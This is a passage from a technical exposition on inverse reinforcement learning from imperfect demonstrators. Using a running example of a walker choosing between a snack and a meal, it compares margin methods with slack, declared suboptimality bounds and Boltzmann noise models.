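For a walker who takes the meal on a fraction $p$ of evenings, the average hinge loss is $p\max(0,1-d) + (1-p)\max(0,1+d)$. Between −1 and 1 this is a straight line with slope $1-2p$, so the minimum is at $d=1$ whenever $p$ is more than a half, whether the walker chose the meal six times in ten or eight.

With squared slack, by contrast, each demonstration pulls on $d$ in proportion to its shortfall. At $d = 0.6$, eight meal evenings, each 0.4 short, balance two snack evenings, each 1.6 short. In general, the balance point is $d = 2p-1$.

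| Meal chosen | Lead with linear slack | Lead with squared slack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times in 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 times in 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 times in 10 | −1 | −0.2 |

Linear slack therefore takes a majority vote. With two options and errors that stay in the minority, the learner ends up with the same weights as if the walker had never slipped. But linear slack discards the frequencies. This loses useful information if the walker slips more often when less is at stake, because the difference between eight and six in ten is then evidence about how much better the meal is, but not if the walker daydreams equally often whatever the stakes.

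The difference between a lead of 1 and a lead of 0.6 is only a matter of scale at a single fork, but it matters when several situations share the same weights. Suppose the walker also chooses the snack over an empty clearing every time. With linear slack, the learned weights stay at 1.11 for the snack and 2.74 for the meal. With squared slack, the snack stays at 1.11 but the meal drops to 2.19, because the learner treats two daydreams as signs of a weaker preference. If the meal is then moved to eight steps from the fork, the walker still prefers it, at 4.30 against 3.6. The linear learner also chooses the meal, but the squared learner chooses the snack. The linear learner is accurate partly by luck, because the walker's true leads at the two forks, 3.69 and 3.6, are nearly equal, and so are the margins.

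The slack penalty determines how much the regularisation interferes with the vote. With linear slack and eight meals in ten, the lead stays at 1 while the regularisation weight λ is below about 0.80. With six in ten, the limit is about 0.27. Above those limits the lead shrinks. At λ = 1 it is 0.80 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so a learner with a low slack penalty retains some information about frequency. Raising the penalty without limit makes the learner choose the reward with the smallest total violation. It doesn't restore the hard constraints, because no reward satisfies them.

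These results assume the same margin for both choices. With the loss that counts states the demonstrator did not visit, a meal evening requires the meal to lead by 1, while a snack evening requires the snack to lead by 3. With linear slack, the learner still prefers the majority choice. Squared slack gives $d = 4p-3$, which is 0.2 for eight meals in ten and −0.6 for six in ten. The learner then prefers the snack whenever the meal's share is below three quarters, even if the walker chose the meal on most evenings. This combination is plausible, since Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack in their experiments. They also divided each demonstration's charge by the square of its path length, which at this fork would give the shorter path to the snack still more weight.

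### When no option has a majority

Suppose the fork has a third path to the clearing, and the walker takes the meal on 40 per cent of evenings and the snack and the clearing on 30 per cent each. The meal is still the most frequent choice. Let the learner try giving it a lead of $d$ over both of the others, with $d$ between 0 and 1. The average hinge loss is

$$0.4(1-d) + 0.6(1+d) = 1 + 0.2d$$

This is smallest at $d=0$. Squared slack gives $0.4(1-d)^2 + 0.6(1+d)^2$, which also rises from $d=0$. Lowering the meal below the others raises both losses, because the snack and the clearing are each still required to score higher than the other. The learner therefore gives all three paths the same value. That value is zero because the clearing is empty, so both weights are zero too. With slack, the learner ends up with a reward of zero everywhere, which the margin was meant to exclude.

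The meal loses because whenever the walker does something else, that evening counts against whichever option is in front. The meal has 40 choices in its favour, and the other 60 all count against it even though they are split between two rivals. With this loss function, an option needs more than half of all choices to come out ahead.

Statisticians call this a failure of Fisher consistency. A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it on unlimited data leads to the best possible decision, which here is to pick the most frequent option. The same loss is used in multiclass support vector machines, and *Learning to Search* notes that margin planning reduces to the ordinary two-class machine when there are only two alternatives. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, showed that a method can be consistent for two classes but not when extended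 to more. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, reviewed several common extensions and proposed two ways to repair the inconsistent ones, one of which adds bounded constraints. The fault therefore lies in how this loss compares the chosen option with its best rival, and other multiclass margin losses avoid it.

In route planning, the classes are whole paths, and there may be millions of them. A commuter who crosses a city by a slightly different route each day will rarely take any one path more than half the time. The method still works in many such cases because the margin grows with the difference between paths. Suppose the far path splits around a pond, and a walker passes the pond on the left on 30 per cent of evenings, passes it on the right on another 30, and takes the near path on the remaining 40. If all three routes count as equally different,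 the far routes' learned lead over the near path is zero. If the loss between left and right is only 0.1, while the loss between either of them and the near path stays at 1, linear slack gives both far routes a lead of 0.9, because the evenings spent on either one now count together against the near path.

Gammelli and colleagues are right that slack can produce an informative reward where hard constraints produce none, but this depends on how the mistakes are distributed. It works for a walker who slips two times in ten between two paths, but fails when mistakes are frequent and varied enough to leave the best option without a majority.

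The same arithmetic applies to the hinge loss that Patel and colleagues used on language models in 2025. Each of their pairs has only two options, so the correct pairs can outweigh a minority in which the tuned model wrote the more toxic text. But this requires the learned reward to treat several choices alike. It has to do so for the walker, who faces the same fork every evening. No two completions are quite the same, so a flexible enough reward model can fit a mistaken pair by learning something peculiar to it.

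### What slack measures

Slack is an upper limit on the demonstrator's regret under the learned reward. If the margin is zero, the shortfall $h_i$ equals that regret, and adding a margin can only increase the shortfall. Minimising total slack therefore favours a reward under which the demonstrator lost little, while the margin penalises rewards that achieve this by making everything worth the same.

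The slack also limits how far the learner's path departs from the demonstration. The learner picks a path that scores at least as well as the demonstrated one under $w$, so that path's loss cannot exceed $h_i$. *Learning to Search* emphasises this property because its goal is to mimic the demonstrator.

Neither property explains why the demonstrator fell short. Each of the two snack evenings gets a slack of 2, whether the walker was tired, the kitchen had run out of the meal, or the walker just wanted a snack. The learned reward also doesn't predict further slips, because an optimal planner using it chooses the meal every evening, even though the walker chose the snack on two of the ten recorded evenings.

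Zero slack is not evidence that the demonstrator chose well. The short-sighted walker takes the snack every evening, so his choices never contradict each other, and the learner can satisfy all the constraints they impose by inferring that he prefers the snack. Slack measures how much the demonstrations disagree with the best reward the learner can find, and a mistake made every time produces no disagreement.

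Ratliff and colleagues do give a guarantee for a learner that meets one planning problem after another, but it assumes there are no such disagreements. In each round, the learner plans a path with its current weights, sees the demonstrator's path, pays the loss between the two and updates. Suppose that some weights $w^{*}$ would have fitted every demonstration with its full margin, so that no slack was needed in any round. Then the total loss over $n$ rounds grows no faster than in proportion to

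$$\|w^{*}\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$$

Going from a hundred rounds to ten thousand multiplies this limit by about 13.5, so the limit on the average loss per round falls to about a seventh. Researchers call this a regret bound, but regret here measures how far the learner falls short of matching the demonstrator, not how well the demonstrator chose.

No such $w^{*}$ exists for a walker who slips even once at the same fork. Ratliff and colleagues say they can instead bound the learner's loss by a multiple of the best achievable loss, and that this multiple grows as the margin shrinks. The guarantee that relies on $w^{*}$ therefore covers only demonstrators consistent enough to need no slack.

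### Detours that never cancel

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell report that the routes people draw or drive are often a few per cent longer than necessary. Slack absorbs small errors, but they found that a good deal of demonstration is suboptimal enough to harm generalisation. In their example, a person crossing a lawn stays very far from an obstacle. The learner's features don't distinguish one patch of grass from another, so a path that passes closer to the obstacle has a lower cost whenever grass has any positive cost, and no cost function the learner can express makes the demonstrated path optimal.

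These errors may be random in size, but they don't average out, because no path can be shorter than the shortest. Suppose the designer has fixed the cost of road at 1 per metre, and the learner has to find the cost $c$ of a metre of grass. In one demonstration, a person follows 15 metres of road to avoid crossing 10 metres of grass. With a margin of 1, this requires $10c \geq 16$, so $c$ must be at least 1.6. In several others, the person crosses a lawn by an 11-metre curve when a 10-metre straight line was available. Each of these demonstrations falls short of the margin by $c$ plus a constant. That shortfall is smallest when $c$ is zero, so every such error pushes the learner's estimate of $c$ down.

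With linear slack, the road demonstration pulls the cost of grass up with a strength of 10, the number of metres avoided, and each lawn pulls it down with a strength of 1. Eleven slightly roundabout walks together pull harder than the one clear choice, so the learned cost of grass falls to zero. A planner using that cost will cut across the grass where the person took the road. *Learning to Search* shows this with satellite images, where one wide detour forces down the cost of grass and the planner then fails to reproduce a second path it could otherwise have matched.

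Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell offer two repairs. The first divides each path's terrain counts by their overall size before subtracting, so that it compares the mix of terrain along each path instead of the amount. A curved walk and a straight walk over the same lawn are both entirely grass, so comparing them no longer changes the cost of grass. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell prove that the altered update still points in broadly the same direction as the original, except when the two paths have the same mix, and in their example it restores the second path.

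The other repair drops the requirement that the demonstrated path itself be optimal. The learner draws a corridor of a set width around that path, finds the lowest-cost path inside it, and requires only that this path have a lower cost than those outside. Small wobbles in the demonstration then have no effect. The objective is no longer convex, so the search can settle on a poor solution, though in the authors' experience this causes little trouble with more than a few examples. They choose the width by testing on held-out paths. The method assumes that the demonstrator's errors are small in distance, which suits a hand-drawn route but would not help with a walker who takes the wrong path at a fork.

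When no cost function explains a person's detour, the slack is the same whether or not the detour was a mistake. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out that the learner may be unable to reproduce the path a person prefers because the features leave something out or the planner is limited. For example, someone might keep away from a wall because of a bad smell that no sensor measures.

### The 2011 comparison

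In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) used imperfect demonstrations to compare margin methods with methods that model the demonstrator as choosing noisily. Their own method combines a noise model with a Gaussian process, a statistical tool for fitting smooth curves of unknown shape, so the reward can be a nonlinear function of the features.

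The first test world was a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Its true reward was positive near both of two colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The learners received between 4 and 128 short paths sampled from a noisy model of choice. The second test world was a simulated three-lane highway on which the driver should go as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when near a police vehicle. Its demonstrations came both from the noisy model and from people driving the simulator.

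The researchers scored each method by its "expected value difference", which is how much less true reward the best policy for the learned reward is expected to earn than the best policy for the true reward. They scored the best deterministic policy for each reward, because scoring noisy policies would have penalised margin methods unfairly. They repeated each test in eight random environments and also tried each learned reward in four new ones.

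With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian-process method did as well in the grid world as if it had known the true reward. A noise model with a linear reward and an earlier margin-based method by the same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), both improved with more data but still did worse. The margin-based method builds new features by combining simple ones, and it assumes the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. Levine and colleagues attribute its errors mainly to the demonstrator's mistakes. It had learned an overly complicated reward under which the noisy demonstrator would have been optimal. A flexible reward carries this risk because it lets the learner explain a mistake as a preference.

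Five other margin methods, including *Maximum Margin Planning*, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and the method of *Learning to Search*, did consistently worse than these three. The main paper ranks them but leaves their scores to supplementary tables, so it does not show how large the gap was or how it changed with more data. The supplementary page by Levine and colleagues still lists the 2010 margin method among the three best performers on the human driving task.

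Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the margin methods' poor results to the assumption of optimality. The synthetic mistakes came from the noise model that the winning method assumes, so that method modelled the demonstrator correctly while the margin methods did not. The human driving is a fairer test on this point. The Gaussian-process method did about equally well with human and synthetic demonstrations, and Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise model describes human error reasonably well. But the people were driving in a simulator and trying to follow a rule the researchers had set, so their errors were probably lapses in execution more than errors of judgement.

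The methods also differed in the rewards they could represent. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods with a noise model to perform comparably if good features are known. *Maximum Margin Planning* and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm are linear, so they would have struggled on these tasks even with a perfect demonstrator. But two of the five weaker methods, including the one from *Learning to Search*, can learn nonlinear rewards and still did worse than the linear method with a noise model. This suggests that the treatment of mistakes mattered, though these methods differ in other ways too. The experiments are fifteen years old and used small simulated worlds, so they are better evidence about those algorithms than about margin losses in general.

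## Stating in advance how suboptimal the demonstrator may be

A learner that fits slack estimates how far the demonstrations fall short only as it chooses a reward, and a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time produces no slack. The alternative is to declare in advance a number ε, the most that the demonstrator could be losing by their own reward. The learner then keeps every reward under which the loss is at most ε, and these rewards make up the feasible reward set. The idea has a precedent in inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from observed decisions. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) considers an observer who knows in advance how suboptimal the agent's decisions are.

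Take the short-sighted walker, who picks the snack every evening. Let the rewards of the snack and the meal, $s$ and $m$, be non-negative and sum to 1. Without some such rule a bound would mean nothing, because shrinking all the rewards would shrink the loss too. The true rewards of 4 and 10 become 0.286 and 0.714. Choosing the snack loses $0.729m - 0.9s$ whenever that is positive, and since $s = 1-m$, this equals $1.629m - 0.9$. A bound of ε therefore requires

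$$m \leq \frac{0.9+\epsilon}{1.629}$$

| Declared bound ε | Largest meal share allowed | True share of 0.714 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | excluded |
| 0.1 | 0.614 | excluded |
| 0.264 | 0.714 | on the edge of the set |
| 0.5 | 0.859 | inside |
| 0.729 | 1 | inside, with nothing excluded |

A bound of 0 is the ordinary assumption of optimality. A bound of 0.1 allows for some mistakes by the walker but still excludes the true meal share. The set includes the true share only once the bound reaches about 0.264, the walker's actual loss (3.69 divided by 14). At that bound, the true share is on the edge of the set, because any larger share would make the loss exceed the bound.

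### Occupancy measures and linear constraints

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this calculation to any finite decision process and any number of demonstrators. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of a state and an action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\right]$$

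The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1. A walker on the near path spends 0.1 on the choice at the fork, 0.09 on the snack and 0.81 at the resting place. Multiplying each share by the reward for that pair and summing gives the policy's value, $r\cdot d$, on a scale that the same factor has shrunk. The loss of a demonstrator with occupancy $d$ is then

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{\tilde d}\; r\cdot\tilde d - r\cdot d$$

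where $\tilde d$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies.

Let demonstrator $k$ have occupancy $d^k$ and declared bound $\epsilon^k$, and let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states. A reward, non-negative and summing to 1 over all pairs, is feasible if there is a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v - r\cdot d^k \leq \epsilon^k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad v(s) \geq r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \;\text{ for every } s,a$$

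The second condition makes $v(s)$ an upper bound on the return any policy can achieve from state $s$. The first requires each demonstrator's return to fall short of that upper bound by no more than their stated limit. The smallest possible upper bound is the optimal value, so a suitable $v$ exists exactly when every demonstrator's loss is within their limit. All the conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard linear program can search the set.

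The walker's figures above omit the factor $1-\gamma$. With a discount of 0.9, this factor makes every loss one tenth as large, so on Kim and colleagues' scale the bound would have to be at least about 0.026 to admit the true reward. A bound of 0.1 on that scale would not exclude any reward at this fork.

### Adding more demonstrators

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the joint set can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose the walker's bound is 0.3, which allows a meal share of up to 0.737. A neighbour with the same tastes and a bound of 0.1 takes the meal. If the snack were better, she would lose $0.9 - 1.629m$, which can be at most 0.1, so $m$ must be at least 0.491. Together, the two bounds restrict the meal share to between 0.491 and 0.737 without assuming that either demonstrator is optimal.

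Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set if and only if some reward still in it would make that demonstrator lose more than their own bound. A second snack-taker with a bound of 0.4 would not shrink the set, since no remaining reward makes him lose more than 0.3. One with a bound of 0.28 would lower the limit to 0.724.

They also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the newcomer's bound is below $\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the share of her time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and $N$ is the number of pairs they did visit. This works because a reward that is equal on every visited pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the newcomer loses exactly $\alpha/N$ under it, so a smaller bound rules it out. The threshold can be tiny. If earlier demonstrators visited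 500 pairs and the newcomer spends a tenth of her time elsewhere, her bound must be below 0.0002 to pass the test.

All of this assumes that no declared bound is too small. If one is, the set of candidate rewards still shrinks, but it may exclude the true reward.

### How close the set comes to the right rewards

Kim and colleagues count a reward as right if the truly optimal behaviour, with occupancy $d^*$, is optimal under it. They measure the error of the whole set by its worst member, the reward under which $d^*$ would lose the most. Their first guarantee says that this worst loss is at most

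$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)}\;\left\{\|d-d^{*}\|_1+\epsilon\right\}$$

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and their weighted averages, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences in occupancy. If somebody behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound, the set contains only rewards that are right or nearly right. Good behaviour alone is not enough, since a loose bound weakens the guarantee by its full amount.

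The second guarantee does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, and even bad behaviour can be informative. Suppose a walker always goes to the clearing, which is known to be worth nothing, and declares a bound equal to his true loss of 0.521. Under any candidate reward he loses the value of the better food he missed, so neither $0.9s$ nor $0.729m$ may exceed 0.521. That leaves a meal share between 0.421 and 0.714, which excludes every reward that puts more than 0.579 on the snack. The snack-taker's behaviour can never exclude those rewards, however tight his bound, because a higher snack reward only makes his choice look better. The walker's bound still allows some wrong rewards, with meal shares from 0.421 to 0.552, and under the worst of them the far path loses 0.21.

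The general argument splits a demonstrator's loss under a wrong reward into two parts, the loss of the optimal behaviour and the amount by which that behaviour's return still exceeds the demonstrator's. If the first part exceeds δ and the second exceeds $\epsilon^k-\delta$, the total exceeds the bound and the constraint removes that reward. Kim and colleagues ensure that the second part is large enough by comparing the wrong reward with a right one. Under the right reward, the demonstrator's loss must lie within δ of the declared bound, and switching to the wrong reward must raise the optimal behaviour's return by more than the demonstrator's. If every wrong reward has some demonstrator who meets these conditions, the worst loss in the set is at most δ.

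This guarantee needs nearly tight bounds as well as sufficient coverage, because a demonstrator whose bound far exceeds their loss under every right reward cannot meet the first condition. Kim and colleagues describe the guarantee as needing only sufficient coverage, though they do show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

Even with a perfect result, the feasible set always includes constant rewards, because they make all behaviour optimal. To avoid returning one, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as random choice. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount adds another linear constraint, which a constant reward violates.

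### Comparison with noise models and rankings

Kim and colleagues prove that two common alternatives can have a constant error even when their own first guarantee is arbitrarily tight. One assigns each demonstrator a fixed rationality coefficient β, the constant in the Boltzmann rule, and finds the reward that makes all the recorded choices most probable. The other learns from rankings, which are judgements that one demonstration is better than another.

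Kim and colleagues' example for the noise model has two actions. One good demonstrator almost always takes the right action and has a small bound, while many bad ones always take the wrong action and have a bound of 1, the maximum. Under the set approach, a bound of 1 excludes nothing, so the bad demonstrators have no effect. The noise model adds up the evidence from every demonstrator, so enough bad ones outweigh the good one. If β is 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each bad one, their formula implies that 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.5.

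This result requires a positive β even for people whose bound allows for the worst possible choices. If β were zero, their choices would not affect the fitted reward, and the construction would fail. The proof also fixes every β before fitting the reward, so it does not cover methods that estimate β from the data.

The construction for rankings has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second, and one takes the third. The learner is given only the comparisons that rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. It puts all the reward on the second action because two comparisons favour that action and only one favours the best. If the same calculation also includes the comparisons that rank the best demonstrator above the middle two, all the reward moves to the best action. The set approach, meanwhile, is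 given a bound of 0 on the best demonstrator's suboptimality, which identifies that demonstrator as optimal. So the proposition shows that these estimators can fail, but part of the difference comes from the information each method is given.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. Each demonstrator erred systematically because it knew about only some of the portals and planned as if the others did not exist. They recorded 100 paths of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. They scored each learned reward by how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under it, so a lower score is better.

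| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th knows k portals | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The k-th knows k portals | Noise model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Noise model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows only one portal, none of them is close to optimal. The method still infers the reward by combining demonstrations from people who are each competent in one place. It could not do this if they all overlooked the same portal.

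The bound was 0.1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew all twenty. The noise model's β was likewise 1 for everyone, so neither method used information about which demonstrators were better. At a bound of 0.1, the simple coverage test could guarantee progress only if earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten state-action pairs, so it does not explain the improvement here. Some of the gain may also come from the baseline used to choose among feasible rewards. The experiment compares whole methods, so it does not separate the baseline's effect from the bound's. The score also fails to penalize a constant reward, which would get a perfect 0.

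The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 2,000 training problems in arithmetic. Each problem takes a chain of one to five tool calls to solve, using five tools such as "add" and "power". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The baseline for choosing a reward wrote the placeholder everywhere. Kim and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the learned model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name, on 200 held-out problems over ten runs. It rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five and averaged 0.702, compared with 0.323 for the noise model. They calculate that a constant reward would get 0.5.

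The neural version of the method replaces the hard constraints with squared penalties, so it again allows some slack. The demonstrators in both experiments were programs that lacked clearly defined pieces of information, so we don't yet know how well the method works with people.

### When one demonstrator is known to be optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) had already combined declared bounds with the feasible set, but it requires one demonstrator to be optimal. In its example, a racing team watches a professional driver alongside test drivers and newcomers. The professional's driving determines which actions are best, and the others' driving limits how much worse the alternatives can be.

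If an optimal demonstrator takes the meal at the fork, the meal share must be at least 0.552. Adding the snack-taker with a bound of 0.264 caps the share at 0.714. Without the optimal demonstrator, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 0.714. A suboptimal demonstrator thus limits how strongly the demonstrators can be inferred to prefer the best option to the one they rejected, which optimal behaviour cannot do.

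Poiani and colleagues show that the extra constraints affect only actions that a suboptimal demonstrator takes and the optimal one does not. These constraints are useful when the demonstrators behave differently but perform almost equally well. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more rules nothing out, because no policy can lose more than that. Their bound must hold from every state, whereas Kim and colleagues' applies to the average over starting states and so is a weaker assumption. The smaller set of rewards also takes more data to estimate, and the number of samples needed grows as the suboptimal demonstrators take some of their actions more rarely. The paper is theoretical and leaves practical algorithms to later work.

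### Weighing the demonstrator against a prior guess

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, avoid declaring a bound. They work with costs instead of rewards and start from a guess $\hat c$ at the true costs, made without looking at the demonstrations. Their learner then solves

$$\min_{c}\;\; \alpha\|c-\hat c\|_2^2 + \rho_c(\pi_E) - \rho_c^{*}$$

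where $\rho_c(\pi_E)$ is the demonstrator's expected cost under $c$ and $\rho_c^{*}$ is the lowest achievable cost. The difference between them is the demonstrator's loss, and α determines how much loss the learner will accept to stay near the guess. Junca and Leiva motivate this by saying that requiring exact optimality makes the problem infeasible when the demonstrator is suboptimal. Strictly, that holds only if the permitted costs exclude those that make any behaviour optimal, such as zero everywhere.

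Junca and Leiva's main experiment concerns a shop that stocks up to 15 units of a product. The true ordering cost is 3 per unit, the holding cost is 0.5 and the selling price is 15, and the best policy restocks to 14 units. The demonstrator acts as if the ordering cost were 5 and the holding cost 8, so it consistently keeps too little stock. Starting from guesses of 4 for the ordering cost, 2 for the holding cost and 14 for the price, with α at 0.1, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The resulting policy matched the best one except in the five states with the most stock. But the estimated holding cost moved from 2 to 2.3, further from the true 0.5 and towards the demonstrator's mistaken 8, so the systematic error still affected the estimate. Junca and Leiva leave the choice of α as an open problem.

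Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, explains that a suboptimal demonstrator's loss is positive even at the true weights, so minimising it leads the learner to what he calls "compromise weights". His method looks instead for weights whose best solution is at least as good as the observed action on every measure. It predicted such solutions better than standard inverse optimisation in 14 of 15 comparisons. The method suits wasteful mistakes, such as a delivery route that is both slower and more expensive than necessary. It would not help with the snack-taker if the measures are the amounts of snack and meal, because the far path brings more meal but less snack. Only the snack-taker's own choice would qualify, so the method would treat it as optimal.

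### Choosing the bound

A declared bound is attractive mainly because it requires no account of why the demonstrator errs. The walker may take the snack because he looks only one step ahead, or because he wrongly believes the far path is closed. With a bound of 0.3, the true reward stays in the set in either case.

Staying in the set is only a modest gain, though, because the set also contains every reward that favours the snack, and these take up three quarters of the permitted range. If the learner uses Kim and colleagues' selection rule with random choice as the baseline, it picks the reward that assigns all the value to the snack. It does this whatever the bound, so even a correct ε does not change the answer for a single demonstrator with a constant bias.

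The bound must also be on the reward's own scale, but the person stating it does not know the reward. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) distinguishes absolute suboptimality, a difference in value, from relative suboptimality, a ratio. A ratio may be easier to judge. For example, a coach might say that a player achieves at least half of what is possible without knowing how much the player values winning. The snack-taker gets 49 per cent of the best value whatever the units. But the ratio depends on where zero lies, so adding 1 to the reward of every state raises it to 79 per cent, even though the choice and the loss are the same.

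When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on held-out data. Violations are a weak guide because a constant reward satisfies every bound, even a bound of 0, so the basic set is never empty. Held-out performance helps only if it is measured against something other than more behaviour of the same kind.

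Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) take a more cautious approach to auctions in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*. They keep every pair of a value and an error ε that is consistent with an advertiser's bids, where ε is how much the advertiser could have gained on average by making one fixed bid throughout. Applied to Microsoft's search auctions, the method indicated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below their values. The error was tiny for some of an advertiser's listings but spread out far from zero for most, so a single bound would have suited few of them.

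For the walker who takes snacks, this set includes a meal share of 0.614 paired with a loss of 0.1, and a share of 0.714 paired with a loss of 0.264. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) then selects the value with the smallest regret. For this walker, that would mean a meal share of 0.552 or less, which again excludes the true share. Choosing any other pair requires knowledge of the walker that his snack evenings do not provide.

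## Modelling the demonstrator as noisily rational

The most common way to relax the assumption of optimality is to assume that the worse an action is, the less often the demonstrator takes it. This model specifies a pattern of mistakes without limiting the total loss, whereas a declared bound limits the loss but leaves open which mistakes the demonstrator makes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, recount that several groups with different motives arrived at this model soon after the first margin methods appeared.

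### From values to probabilities

Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the action has value $Q(s,a)$. A perfect optimiser would put all the probability on the best action. The Boltzmann model adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly π spreads its probability, so the demonstrator maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

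At the maximum, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $\beta Q(s,a)$ plus a constant. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, this gives

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q(s,b))}$$

The entropy bonus represents whatever keeps a person from always finding the best action. It doesn't have to mean that people enjoy being unpredictable. The rationality coefficient β sets the weight of value relative to the bonus.

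With two actions, the odds of taking the better one are $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is its lead over the other. The meal leads by 3.69, so the walker takes it on 59 per cent of evenings if β is 0.1, 80 per cent if β is 0.38, and 98 per cent if β is 1.

### Choosing actions or choosing paths

Researchers use two versions of this rule, which differ in what they take $Q$ to be. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined a prior over reward functions with the evidence from the demonstrator's actions. The usual likelihood in this approach, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, uses the ordinary optimal values:

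$$P(D\mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(\beta Q^{*}(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^{*}(s,b))}, \qquad P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded choices, $P(R)$ is the prior, and $P(R\mid D)$ is the posterior, the learner's distribution over rewards after seeing $D$. Since $Q^*$ is the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, this demonstrator can err at any step but chooses as if no errors will follow.

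In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues chose the probability distribution over whole paths that has the highest entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature counts. Under that distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the data. Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect.

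One can also compute this version step by step, using a "soft" value function in place of the ordinary one:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\left(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)\right)$$

The probability of an action is then $\exp(\beta(Q^{\text{soft}}-V^{\text{soft}}))$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It is at least as large as the best single value, and it grows when several options are good.

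The step-by-step form also handles random transitions, where a person cannot choose a whole path in advance because part of it depends on chance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the model to such environments. In the later version, maximum causal entropy, each choice depends only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

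The two versions agree at the walker's fork because the walker has no choices left after it. They disagree once a path branches. Suppose two paths lead to equally good meals in the same number of steps, one of them splits around a pond, and there is no discounting. The version based on optimal values gives the undivided path a probability of one half and each side of the pond one quarter, while the path version gives each of the three routes one third.

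Neither answer is obviously right, because the first makes a route less likely just because it contains a choice, and the second makes the pond more popular just because there are two ways round it. If the walker's far path splits around a pond one step after the fork, a walker with a β of 0.38 takes it 80 per cent of the time in the first version and 88 per cent in the soft one. This difference affects the learned reward. If a walker takes the meal on eight evenings in ten, a learner using soft values infers only about 55 per cent of the lead that the other learner infers, and attributes the rest to there being two ways round the pond.

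### Fitting the walker's ten evenings

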